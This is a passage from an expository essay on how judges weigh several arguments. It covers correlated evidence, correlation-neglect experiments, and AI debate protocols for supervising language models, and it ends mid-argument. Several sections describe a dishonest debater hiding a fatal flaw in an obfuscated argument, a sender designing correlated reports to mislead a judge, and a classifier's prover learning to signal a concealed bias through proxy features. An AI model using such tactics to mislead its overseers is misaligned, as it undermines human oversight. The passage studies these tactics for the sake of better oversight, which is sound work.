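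Scott Alexander had criticised Miller for some very extreme odds. He corrected this in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments on the Lab Leak Debate*, because Miller had convinced him that those odds weren't meant seriously. The correction weakens the complaint against Miller, but doesn't help a judge decide how large a ratio can reasonably be.

A judge can limit a likelihood ratio by allowing for a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a calculation shows that a piece of evidence has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under zoonosis and is certain otherwise. If there is a 1% chance that the data behind the calculation are bad, and the evidence would then be certain under zoonosis too, its probability under zoonosis rises to about 1% and the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 100. If the same bad data also affect other arguments, the judge has to make this allowance for all of them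 together.

Published estimates differ enormously. Alexander's calculation favoured a market origin by 17 to 1. Weissman objects in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that this result depends entirely on a factor of 5,000, which comes from the first known cases being at the market and the first known case of lineage A, an early variant, being near it. Without that factor, the calculation would favour the other side by about 290 to 1.

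Weissman raises ascertainment bias, which arises when investigators are more likely to find cases where they look. If they looked mainly around the market, both items would partly reflect the search. Suppose, for illustration, that each item contributed a factor of 71 and that the second only repeated the first. Counting them once would change the odds from 17 to 1 for the market to about 4 to 1 against it, so a disagreement about dependence alone can decide which side wins.

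Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, arrives at 14,900 to 1 in favour of a laboratory leak. This differs from Alexander's result by a factor of about 250,000. Levin multiplies four factors, which *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, also lists:

| Evidence | Conditional on | Factor in favour of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak occurred in China | — | 2.3 |
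| It occurred in Wuhan | China | 20 |
| Pattern of cases with no known link to the market | Wuhan | 27 |
| Pattern of cases among vendors at the market | Wuhan | 12 |

The second factor is conditional on the first, so multiplying them requires no assumption of independence. But the last two are conditional only on the outbreak being in Wuhan, so multiplying them assumes that, for a given origin, the pattern of cases outside the market is independent of the pattern inside it. This is a strong assumption about one epidemic in one city. If the vendors' cases added nothing to the other evidence, the total would be about 1,200 to 1.

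The dispute was still going on in August 2026. Weissman (2026) argues that many signs point to widespread infection before any known cases at the market. Unless all of these signs are spurious, he writes, there is almost no chance that the first human cases were at the market. The chance that all are spurious depends on how the signs are related. For ten signs, each with an even chance of being spurious, it would be about one in a thousand if they were independent, but one in two if they all came from one source.

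Some of the papers Weissman cites overlap. A 2021 paper cited a 2020 paper as support, and the 2020 paper relied on earlier work by other Chinese research groups. A judge shouldn't count such a chain as several separate reports, although other signs of early spread may have their own sources.

### Presuming independence until someone finds a link

A judge can't check every possible connection between arguments in advance. Twenty arguments form 190 pairs, not counting links that involve three or more. Christiano and colleagues study a default called the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the probabilities of two events, but not how the events are related, multiplies them to estimate the probability that both happen, and revises the estimate if someone else points out a link.

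Their main example concerns prime numbers. A number chosen at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Someone may then point out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known links lower the estimate, leaving it about 30% above the original.

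The presumption of independence gives the same initial estimate for primes x and x + 1, with the number of pairs growing without limit. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. We can't tell from the presumption alone which estimates will fail this way.

Christiano and colleagues take the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, who also suggests that if two events have a known common cause and no other link is suspected, they should be treated as independent given that cause. A judge applying this would add up the weights of arguments until a debater identifies something that connects them, and then weigh the connected arguments together.

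This makes the debaters responsible for finding links, and each has a reason to look for double counting on the other side. But they may report only some of the links, and a partial correction can be worse than none. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Alice gives three pros that all state one fact, and Bob gives three cons that all state another. Each argument alone would change the odds by a factor of 4. A judge who counts all six arguments ends at even odds, and so does one who counts each fact once. But if the judge hears only about Bob's repetition and counts his cons once, the odds become 64 to 4 in favour of Alice's claim, a probability of 94%.

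An incomplete set of links can also be contradictory. Christiano and colleagues consider three quantities X, Y and Z, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between X and Y is 0.9, and so is the correlation between Y and Z. Nobody has reported the one between X and Z, so the estimator treats it as 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

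A square can't have a negative average. Two quantities that both follow Y so closely must also be correlated with each other, by at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues think the best guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which keeps the average from being negative. For links among larger groups, they don't know how to make this correction without an exponential increase in computation. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including consistency with proofs, and don't know of any estimator that has all six.

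Reporting every link between arguments wouldn't solve the problem of selected evidence, because debaters could drive the infinite sum to infinity even though its terms were independent.

### Arguing over a network

Kovařík and Carey suggest making the links between arguments part of the debate by representing the world as a Bayesian network. Each variable is a node, arrows run from some nodes to others, and each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Debaters would argue about the value of one node by making claims about the values of others, and the arrows would determine how each claim affects the answer.

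For example, a network for the car could include a node for whether the owner was careful, with arrows to the service history, the garage and the car's chances of lasting. To keep the calculation simple, we use new numbers. Suppose half of all owners are careful, and a car has an 80% chance of lasting three years if its owner was careful and a 20% chance otherwise. Each sign of care, such as the garage, is present for 90% of careful owners and 10% of careless ones.

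On its own, one sign of care multiplies the odds that the car will last by 0.74/0.26, or 2.8. A judge who treats two signs as independent gets an 89% chance that the car will last. The network gives 79%, because both signs affect the answer only through the owner's character, and the car has only an 80% chance of lasting even if the owner is certainly careful. With five signs, the judge who adds their weights would be more than 99% confident, while the network would still give just under 80%.

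If the network is correct, it handles all the kinds of dependence described so far. But Kovařík and Carey warn that Bayesian networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. People weighing a job offer or an immigration policy have no such table, and if the debaters supply one, they can argue about that too. Alice would deny that the garage and the service history have a common cause, and the judge would need a way to settle that before adding anything up.

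### Measuring what a dishonest party can exploit

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) try to measure only the kind of link that would let uninformative evidence pass as informative, rather than mapping all the links. They study systems that sort data into two classes. A classifier, Arthur, sees one part of a picture and has to name the class or answer "don't know". Merlin chooses parts that help Arthur get it right, and Morgana chooses parts that might make him name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the part he sees.

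The aim is to guarantee that the parts Merlin shows are informative in themselves, as measured by precision. Merlin chooses a part of a picture, and a second picture is drawn at random from those that contain the same part. Precision is the probability that both pictures belong to the same class. If the classes are equally common, a precision of 50% means that Merlin's parts provide no evidence about the class.

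Good results from Arthur don't guarantee high precision. Suppose there are six different fish and six different fruits, and the pictures are as follows:

| | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| First class | One fish each | All six fruits |
| Second class | One fruit each | All six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur learns to infer the class from them. He is right about twelve of the fourteen pictures. Morgana can fool him only on the two crowded ones, because all the features that would mislead him are concentrated there. Yet each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so precision is 50%.

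Wäldchen and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric feature correlation. To calculate it:

1. Choose a class and a set of features, such as the first class and the six fish.
2. In both classes, keep only the pictures that contain at least one of these features.
3. For each feature, find the fraction of the kept pictures in the other class that contain it, and divide by the same fraction in the chosen class. For each fish, this is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6.
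4. For each kept picture in the chosen class, take the largest of these ratios among its features, and average the results.

The asymmetric feature correlation (A) is the highest average that any choice of class and features can produce. In this example, A is 6.

The guarantee also depends on how often each side succeeds. Let c be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, and f the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken in the class where it is higher. Let B be the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. Finally, let α be Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, on data that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

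precision ≥ 1 − c − q / (1 − c + q/B), where q = A × f / α

In the fish example, c and f are both 1/7, and B and α are both 1. The formula guarantees a precision of 36%, and the actual precision is 50%. If A were 1 with the same error rates, the formula would guarantee 71%. Lower error rates help only if A is not too large. With c and f at 1%, the guarantee is 98% if A is 1, 90% if A is 10, and a useless 49% if A is 100.

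An auditor can measure c and f on test data, but not A. Wäldchen and colleagues show that A is never greater than the number of features in a single item of data, but this helps little with pictures, which have an enormous number of possible sets of pixels. They can't currently confirm that A is small for any given dataset, and only conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find the features that make it large. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above a bound calculated by assuming that A is small. This is encouraging, but they call for more tests on other data.

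They also tried to make Merlin conceal a bias. Using census data, they trained Arthur to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on the training, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so his choice of feature revealed the sex. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin either showed the sex openly or failed to communicate it, in which case accuracy fell to 45%. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both are strongly correlated with sex, and Merlin could have used them to signal it even with Morgana present.

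The guarantee doesn't extend to AI debate, where the judge sees both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with pairs of neighbouring numbers, an odd one first and an even one second. The classes are rising pairs such as (3, 4) and falling pairs such as (3, 2). A single number, such as a 3 in first place, gives no information about the class, except at the ends of the range, which need adjustments. But suppose Merlin always shows the smaller number and Arthur assumes this. Then a 3 in first place means (3, 4), and a 2 in second place means (3, 2). Morgana can only repeat Merlin's number or reveal the other one, which confirms the pair.

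Arthur therefore always gets the right answer, although neither number alone is evidence for it. As in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect debates, the information comes from which argument a debater chose. If Arthur has to assess each number separately, without knowing who sent it, his and Merlin's best strategy fails a third of the time.

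## Experiments on judges who weigh separate arguments, 2019 to 2026

When two arguments share a source, a judge who adds them up has to notice the overlap and adjust for it. Experiments suggest that people find it harder to notice the overlap than to adjust for it.

### Counting one source four times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates, while another saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages. Participants knew how the numbers were produced, had to pass a quiz about it, and earned more for accurate answers.

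In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which have a higher average, 9.88, because A's 12 is part of all four numbers. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

A's estimate should have a weight of 1/4. Someone who simply averages the four messages gives it 5/8, which is 3/8 too much. Enke and Zimmermann therefore write a participant's answer as

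correct average + 3/8 × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

where χ is 0 for someone who fully corrects for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it.

The groups had 94 people each, mostly students at the University of Bonn. Their answers differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of ten tasks. With ordinary rewards, Enke and Zimmermann found a median χ of 0.68 among people who saw averages and 0.05 among people who saw the separate estimates. Most people in the averages group had a χ close to 0 or 1, meaning they either solved the problem or missed it. Tripling the rewards made people take longer but didn't reduce the neglect.

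Ignoring the overlap doesn't bias the answers in any fixed direction, since A is right on average. In the example the true number was 10, so the naive answer was closer. But naive answers overshoot whenever A is high or low. These errors cost the averages group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

The mistake disappeared in a very easy version with only two computers and one average, where the average was itself the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but sent four messages: A's estimate twice, the average of A and B, and a mixture of three parts A to one part B. People could still copy the right answer from one of the messages, yet χ rose by 0.34 on average. So extra messages cause neglect even when the arithmetic is no harder. In another version, 47 people switched between overlapping and separate estimates and were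 told to check which kind they were getting. This lowered χ by about 0.25, and the vast majority gave correct answers.

This is encouraging for a judge who assumes arguments are independent until a debater points out a link, because people can often correct for overlap once someone alerts them to it. But the participants had a diagram of every link and knew it was accurate, whereas a judge in a debate would hear about a link from one side and probably hear the other side deny it.

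### Designing the overlap to deceive

Nobody was trying to mislead the participants in Bonn, but Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, studied how a sender could deceive a receiver who treats related signals as independent. They proved that a sender with an unlimited number of signals can make this receiver hold almost any belief about a claim, and can choose one belief for when the claim is true and another for when it is false.

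Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the sender wants the receiver to give it a probability of at most 1/3 when it is true and at least 2/3 when it is false. The sender commits in advance to a scheme that produces several reports, each saying "true" or "false". The receiver knows how often each report is right, but multiplies their likelihood ratios as if their errors were independent.

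With one report, the sender succeeds a third of the time, because the report has to be right two times in three for the receiver to move far enough when it is wrong.

With three such reports, the sender can do better. When the claim is true, all three reports are right half the time, and two chosen at random are wrong the other half. Each report is then right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as the receiver believes. But a receiver who sees two reports of "false" and one of "true" calculates odds of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 that the claim is true, or a probability of 1/3. The sender does the reverse when the claim is false, so the receiver is misled half the time.

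The scheme works by not wasting errors. Each report must be wrong a third of the time. If the sender saves all the errors for occasions when two thirds of the reports are wrong, those occasions can make up (1/3)/(2/3), or half, of the total. In general,

share of occasions that mislead = error rate of each report / fraction of reports wrong on those occasions

The last row of this table uses the construction from Levy and colleagues' proof, in which each of m reports is right with probability 1/2 + 1/√m. The other rows are examples they give.

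| Reports | Accuracy of each | Reports wrong on a misleading occasion | How often the receiver is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 5,009 | 98% |

Weak reports are wrong almost half the time, so the sender has plenty of errors to use. The sender needs only a small majority of the reports to be wrong on any one occasion, because the receiver treats even a slight imbalance among thousands of supposedly independent reports as strong evidence. With 10,000 reports, a surplus of 18 for the wrong answer multiplies the odds of that answer by (0.51/0.49)¹⁸, or about 2.

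Repeating a single report can't achieve this. Copies that are all wrong together mislead only as often as one of them is wrong, which is less than half the time. But copying is enough for a sender who wants the receiver to accept a claim whether or not it is true. Suppose the receiver thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true and will accept it at 50%. A single report that always favours a true claim can favour a false one 25% of the time and still raise the odds from 1:4 to even. Ten copies of a weaker report can favour a false claim 87% of the time, because the receiver multiplies ten factors of 1/0.87 and gets about 4.

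A receiver who understood the three-report scheme would always learn the truth, since true and false claims never produce the same number of "true" reports. The receiver is misled only by assuming that the reports are independent.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the receiver notices no correlation and the sender can design as many signals as needed. The sender also faces no opponent who could expose the scheme, and debaters who must use existing evidence usually can't tailor its errors this way. But the theorem does show that even a judge who knows exactly how reliable each argument is by itself can reach the wrong conclusion almost every time.

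### One argument for each answer

Testing judges on ordinary prose is harder because nobody knows the correct weight of each argument, so researchers usually measure whether the judge picks the right answer.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't read the full text then saw both arguments, neither of which replied to the other, and chose an answer. The arguments didn't make the readers more accurate.

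The lack of rebuttals was an obvious possible explanation for the earlier result, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Readers still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result from longer, interactive debates. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, which only the debaters could read. As in the digit experiment, the judge saw only what the debaters chose to reveal. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and highlighting showed the judge that the quotation was genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a small part of their score for every extra round.

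Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultancy sessions were also longer.

The sample was small and unusual. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including twelve members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The researchers added consultancy only partway through collecting the data. When OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate and consultancy did equally well.

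Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between language models helped judges, again over texts the judges could not see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without it, while model judges reached 76% and 48%.

### What these results say about rebuttal

Several differences besides interaction could explain why interactive debate succeeded and separate arguments failed. The debates run by Michael and colleagues also had a hidden text, verified quotations, trained debaters and a judge who could ask questions. The baselines differed too, since Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single unreliable adviser.

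Part of the gap probably arises because the text is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. A judge who can't read a story benefits from almost any well-chosen quotation, whether or not the debaters answer each other.

Michael and colleagues found one sign that replies matter. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. But the study did not include a version without replies for comparison.

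Experiments that change only the number of turns are more informative. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained one model for two-turn debates and another for one-turn debates, and judges were equally accurate on both. It also tested double consultancy, in which the judge hears an advocate for each answer but the advocates don't respond to each other. Judges were about as accurate with double consultancy as with debate on easier questions (82.2% against 82.5%), and slightly less accurate on harder ones (62.0% against 65.7%).

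The May 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues come closest to a current answer. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees. A weaker model, which sees the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is again consultancy, but here the proposer always defends its own answer.

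Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves:

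| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
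| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

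Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time.

However, the critic reads the proposer's solution before speaking, so its opening is already a reply. The experiment shows that one round of criticism was enough, but it doesn't show that two cases prepared in isolation would be. Elasky and colleagues tested a second independent consultant on the programming problems, and it didn't close the gap with debate.

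Programming problems also differ from the decisions Franklin had in mind. If the critic finds one input on which the program fails, the judge knows the program is wrong and has nothing to add up. A judge weighing many inconclusive considerations might need rebuttals more, for instance to learn that a meter was broken, or might need them less if the considerations really are independent.

These experiments mostly measure verdicts on finished arguments, but the prospect of rebuttal is also supposed to deter debaters from making false claims. The one-turn and two-turn models in the 2024 study had equal results, which is some evidence against a large deterrent effect. However, Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on their verdicts and leave the question open.

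### Models that score pros and cons by a formula

Another approach takes the weighing away from the judge. In *Argumentative Large Language Models*, Freedman and colleagues (2024) have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines the strengths into a verdict.

One such formula, known as DF-QuAD, first combines each side separately. If the pros have strengths p₁, p₂, … and the cons have strengths c₁, c₂, …, then

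P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

C = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

The claim starts with a score v, which might be 0.5. Its final score is

v + (1 − v)(P − C) if P is at least as large as C

v − v(C − P) otherwise

The formula for P gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. It treats each pro as a separate event, so two versions of the same pro count twice. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one pro of strength 0.6 and one con of strength 0.8. Its score is 0.4, so the claim counts as false. If the model repeats the pro in different words, P rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and the score rises to 0.52, so the claim counts as true.

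The formula also differs from adding evidence weights. Ten pros of strength 0.5 give P = 0.999, and five cons of the same strength give C = 0.969, so the final score is only 0.515. A judge who added equal weights would find a net balance of five pros. Under the formula, both sides are already so close to the maximum that further arguments hardly change the score.

But the method can handle objections that cancel another argument, which the judge with fixed weights could not. Arguments can have pros and cons of their own, and the same formula uses these to adjust an argument's strength before it counts towards the main claim. The broken meter would be a con against the engine test, and at full strength it would reduce the test's strength to zero. The calculation still leaves out links between two arguments on different branches, such as a common source.

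Freedman and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false claims made from three question sets on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. It was about as accurate as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step. Its main benefit is that a person can see which argument produced the verdict and change that argument's strength. The tests measured only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the strengths are accurate or the arguments are independent.

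### Panels that make the same mistakes

If one model's judgment is unreliable, one remedy is to ask several models and take a majority vote. This works well when their errors are independent. With fifteen such judges, each right 75% of the time, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

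*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that models don't look related merely because both are usually right. This agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make their mistakes more alike. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors, because a tempting wrong option can mislead all of them.

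*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These correlations probably overstate how much the models' judgments depend on one another. A forecast's error is its distance from what happened, so when an event surprises every forecaster, their errors are similar. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. A judge adding evidence weights instead needs to know how related the forecasts are once the outcome is fixed.

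The same difficulty affects D3, a system in which language models play advocates, a judge and jurors to decide which of two answers is better. In one version, three advocates defend each answer separately, and the system combines their defences before the jury votes. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, offer a theorem to justify the extra advocates. According to the theorem, when each answer is scored by its best defence, adding defences increases the expected gap between the better answer and the worse one.

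The theorem assumes that the defences are independent. But in the main experiments GPT-4-Turbo plays every role, so the same misunderstanding could easily appear in all three defences. If all three were identical, the best would be no better than any single one, and the gap wouldn't change.

The theorem can fail even when the defences are independent. Its proof assumes without derivation that taking the best of several defences helps the better answer at least as much as the worse one. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 9 out of 10, while a defence of the worse answer is equally likely to score 5 or 9. With one defence each, the average gap is 2 points. With three independent defences each, the worse answer's best score is 9 seven times out of eight, and the average gap between best scores shrinks to half a point. The extra defences make the answers harder to tell apart because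 they raise only the worse answer's average best score.

In a further theorem about D3, Harrasse and colleagues state that the gap between the two scores settles at the true difference as a debate gets longer. They assume that the average gap approaches that difference, which is the main thing a judge would want them to prove.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proofs. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single juror agreed with human judgments 72.5% of the time and a jury of five agreed 81.3% of the time. Giving the jurors different roles, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, raised the jury's agreement to 85.1%.

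A simple calculation can roughly estimate how independent the jurors were. Five independent jurors, each with a 72.5% chance of being right on every question, would produce a correct majority 86.8% of the time. The jury without roles therefore gained about 9 of the 14 points that independence would have added. A single juror with a role scored 74.8%, so five independent ones would reach 89.4%, and the actual jury gained about 10 of those 15 points. Some of the shortfall may reflect questions that are hard for any juror, but that difficulty is also a shared cause of error, which voting can't remove.

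## Independent support as a condition for a recursive protocol, 2025

When every piece of evidence weighs the same, adding up the weights is the same as taking a majority vote. If each of a hundred pieces points the right way two times in three, each weighs about 3 decibans, and the side with more pieces wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June 2025, presents a debate protocol that can use votes of this kind. The 2025 version explicitly required the votes to be independent. The protocol responds to a weakness in debates that narrow a dispute to a single point.

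### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Alice splits a false total into two halves, and Bob says which half is false, which works only if he knows. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people on physics problems in which the honest side often didn't know which part of the argument was false. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

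Testing whether a number is prime is an example. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows one is false, but he would have to factor x to say which. If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, his guess is right one time in ten. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ranges. After six rounds, Bob is looking in the right range one time in a million. Otherwise, Alice ends up defending a true claim and wins.

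Barnes and Christiano offer a similar example as a simplistic illustration, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that searching for factors is a suspicious way to argue. They also give a recipe that needs no large numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement S that neither side can settle and claims both "S" and "if S, then F". If S is true, the second claim is false; otherwise the first is. A slightly different split lets her repeat this with each claim, so that one claim in four is false, then one in eight, and so on.

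The judge can't reject every long argument in which one error would be fatal, because honest arguments can also have this structure. When Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, there were already about 30 points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single point. A dishonest opponent could also say that such an argument must contain an error, without claiming to know where.

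They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. Writing out the whole argument for inspection often isn't practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own calculation is short.

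### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol lets Bob doubt an argument without finding the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the program has bugs without being able to point to one.

Alice is now the prover, who splits claims into subclaims, and Bob is the estimator, who gives them probabilities. Each round has a stake, which is the most that either side can win or lose in that round. The debate goes as follows:

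1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
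4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on which of the earlier subclaims are true.
5. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the current claim, which may differ from the one he gave before. If Alice said "too low", she receives the stake multiplied by (implied probability − earlier probability). If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If she said "about right", she receives nothing.
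6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. The debate returns to step 2 with a larger stake.
7. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the current claim is true. The judge's answer, 1 or 0, replaces the implied probability in step 5.

Bob loses whatever Alice receives. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 40%, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for her subclaims then imply 70%, she wins 0.30 of the stake, and if they imply 25%, she loses 0.15 of it. The protocol uses a random draw in place of the implied probability, which gives the same result on average.

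In earlier recursive debates, the opponent chose which subclaim to examine, so an opponent who couldn't find the flaw lost. In this protocol, Alice chooses, and she can earn a reward by picking a subclaim that Bob is wrong about, but not if she doesn't know where his error is either.

### What an obfuscated argument earns

In the prime example, Bob assigns probability zero to the claim that x is prime. When Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, he gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent with his zero for the main claim because they depend on one another. The first range is clear with probability 9/10, the second with probability 8/9 if the first is clear, and so on. If the first nine are clear, the tenth certainly isn't. The chance that all ten are clear is therefore zero, so Alice gains nothing in step 5 whatever she predicts.

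Alice then picks a range and divides it into ten, and Bob gives each of the smaller ranges a 99% chance of being clear. After one more division, he gives 99.9%. Suppose a person can now check a range. If Alice has said that 99.9% is too low, she wins 0.001 of the stake 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 of it the other time. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she had said "too high". Bob has no idea where the factor is, but he breaks even because his probabilities are accurate.

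Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has such probabilities against any strategy Alice might use. They start by giving all possible answers equal probability. If Alice could carry out a test that distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth, they adjust his probabilities slightly in the direction that defeats the test, then look for another. A standard theorem limits how many adjustments this can take.

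Nobody could follow this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the truth. The procedure shows only that a suitable strategy of limited size exists, and the size limit grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. The proof also assumes that Bob can draw on Alice's abilities. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says that if the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to steer the argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

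### Why an honest prover needs room for error

A dishonest estimator can also benefit from spreading doubt over many subclaims. Suppose Alice truthfully defends a claim that holds only if 100 subclaims are all true, and Bob gives it a probability of 37%. When she objects that this is too low, Bob gives each subclaim 99% and treats them as independent. His estimates are consistent, because the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. His estimate for the main claim is 63 percentage points too low, but Alice can now find an error of only one point in each subclaim. If she splits one of them into another 100, he can reduce his error on each new subclaim to about a hundredth of a point.

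He couldn't do this if the claim needed only a majority of the 100 subclaims to be true. With 99% for each, a majority would be practically certain, which contradicts his 37% for the claim. To be consistent while treating the subclaims as independent, he would have to give each true subclaim about 49%, and Alice could then pick any of them and win about half the next stake.

The protocol therefore requires an honest prover to have a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. The 2025 version required that errors of up to ε in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ε/2. This definition was faulty, and the 2026 revision replaced it.

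The 2025 proof that honesty pays combines stability with fast-growing stakes. Take ε to be 10 percentage points. Each stake is then 8/ε, or 80, times the one before. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim about which Bob is most wrong. Consider the last round in which his probability for the current claim is off by more than 10 points:

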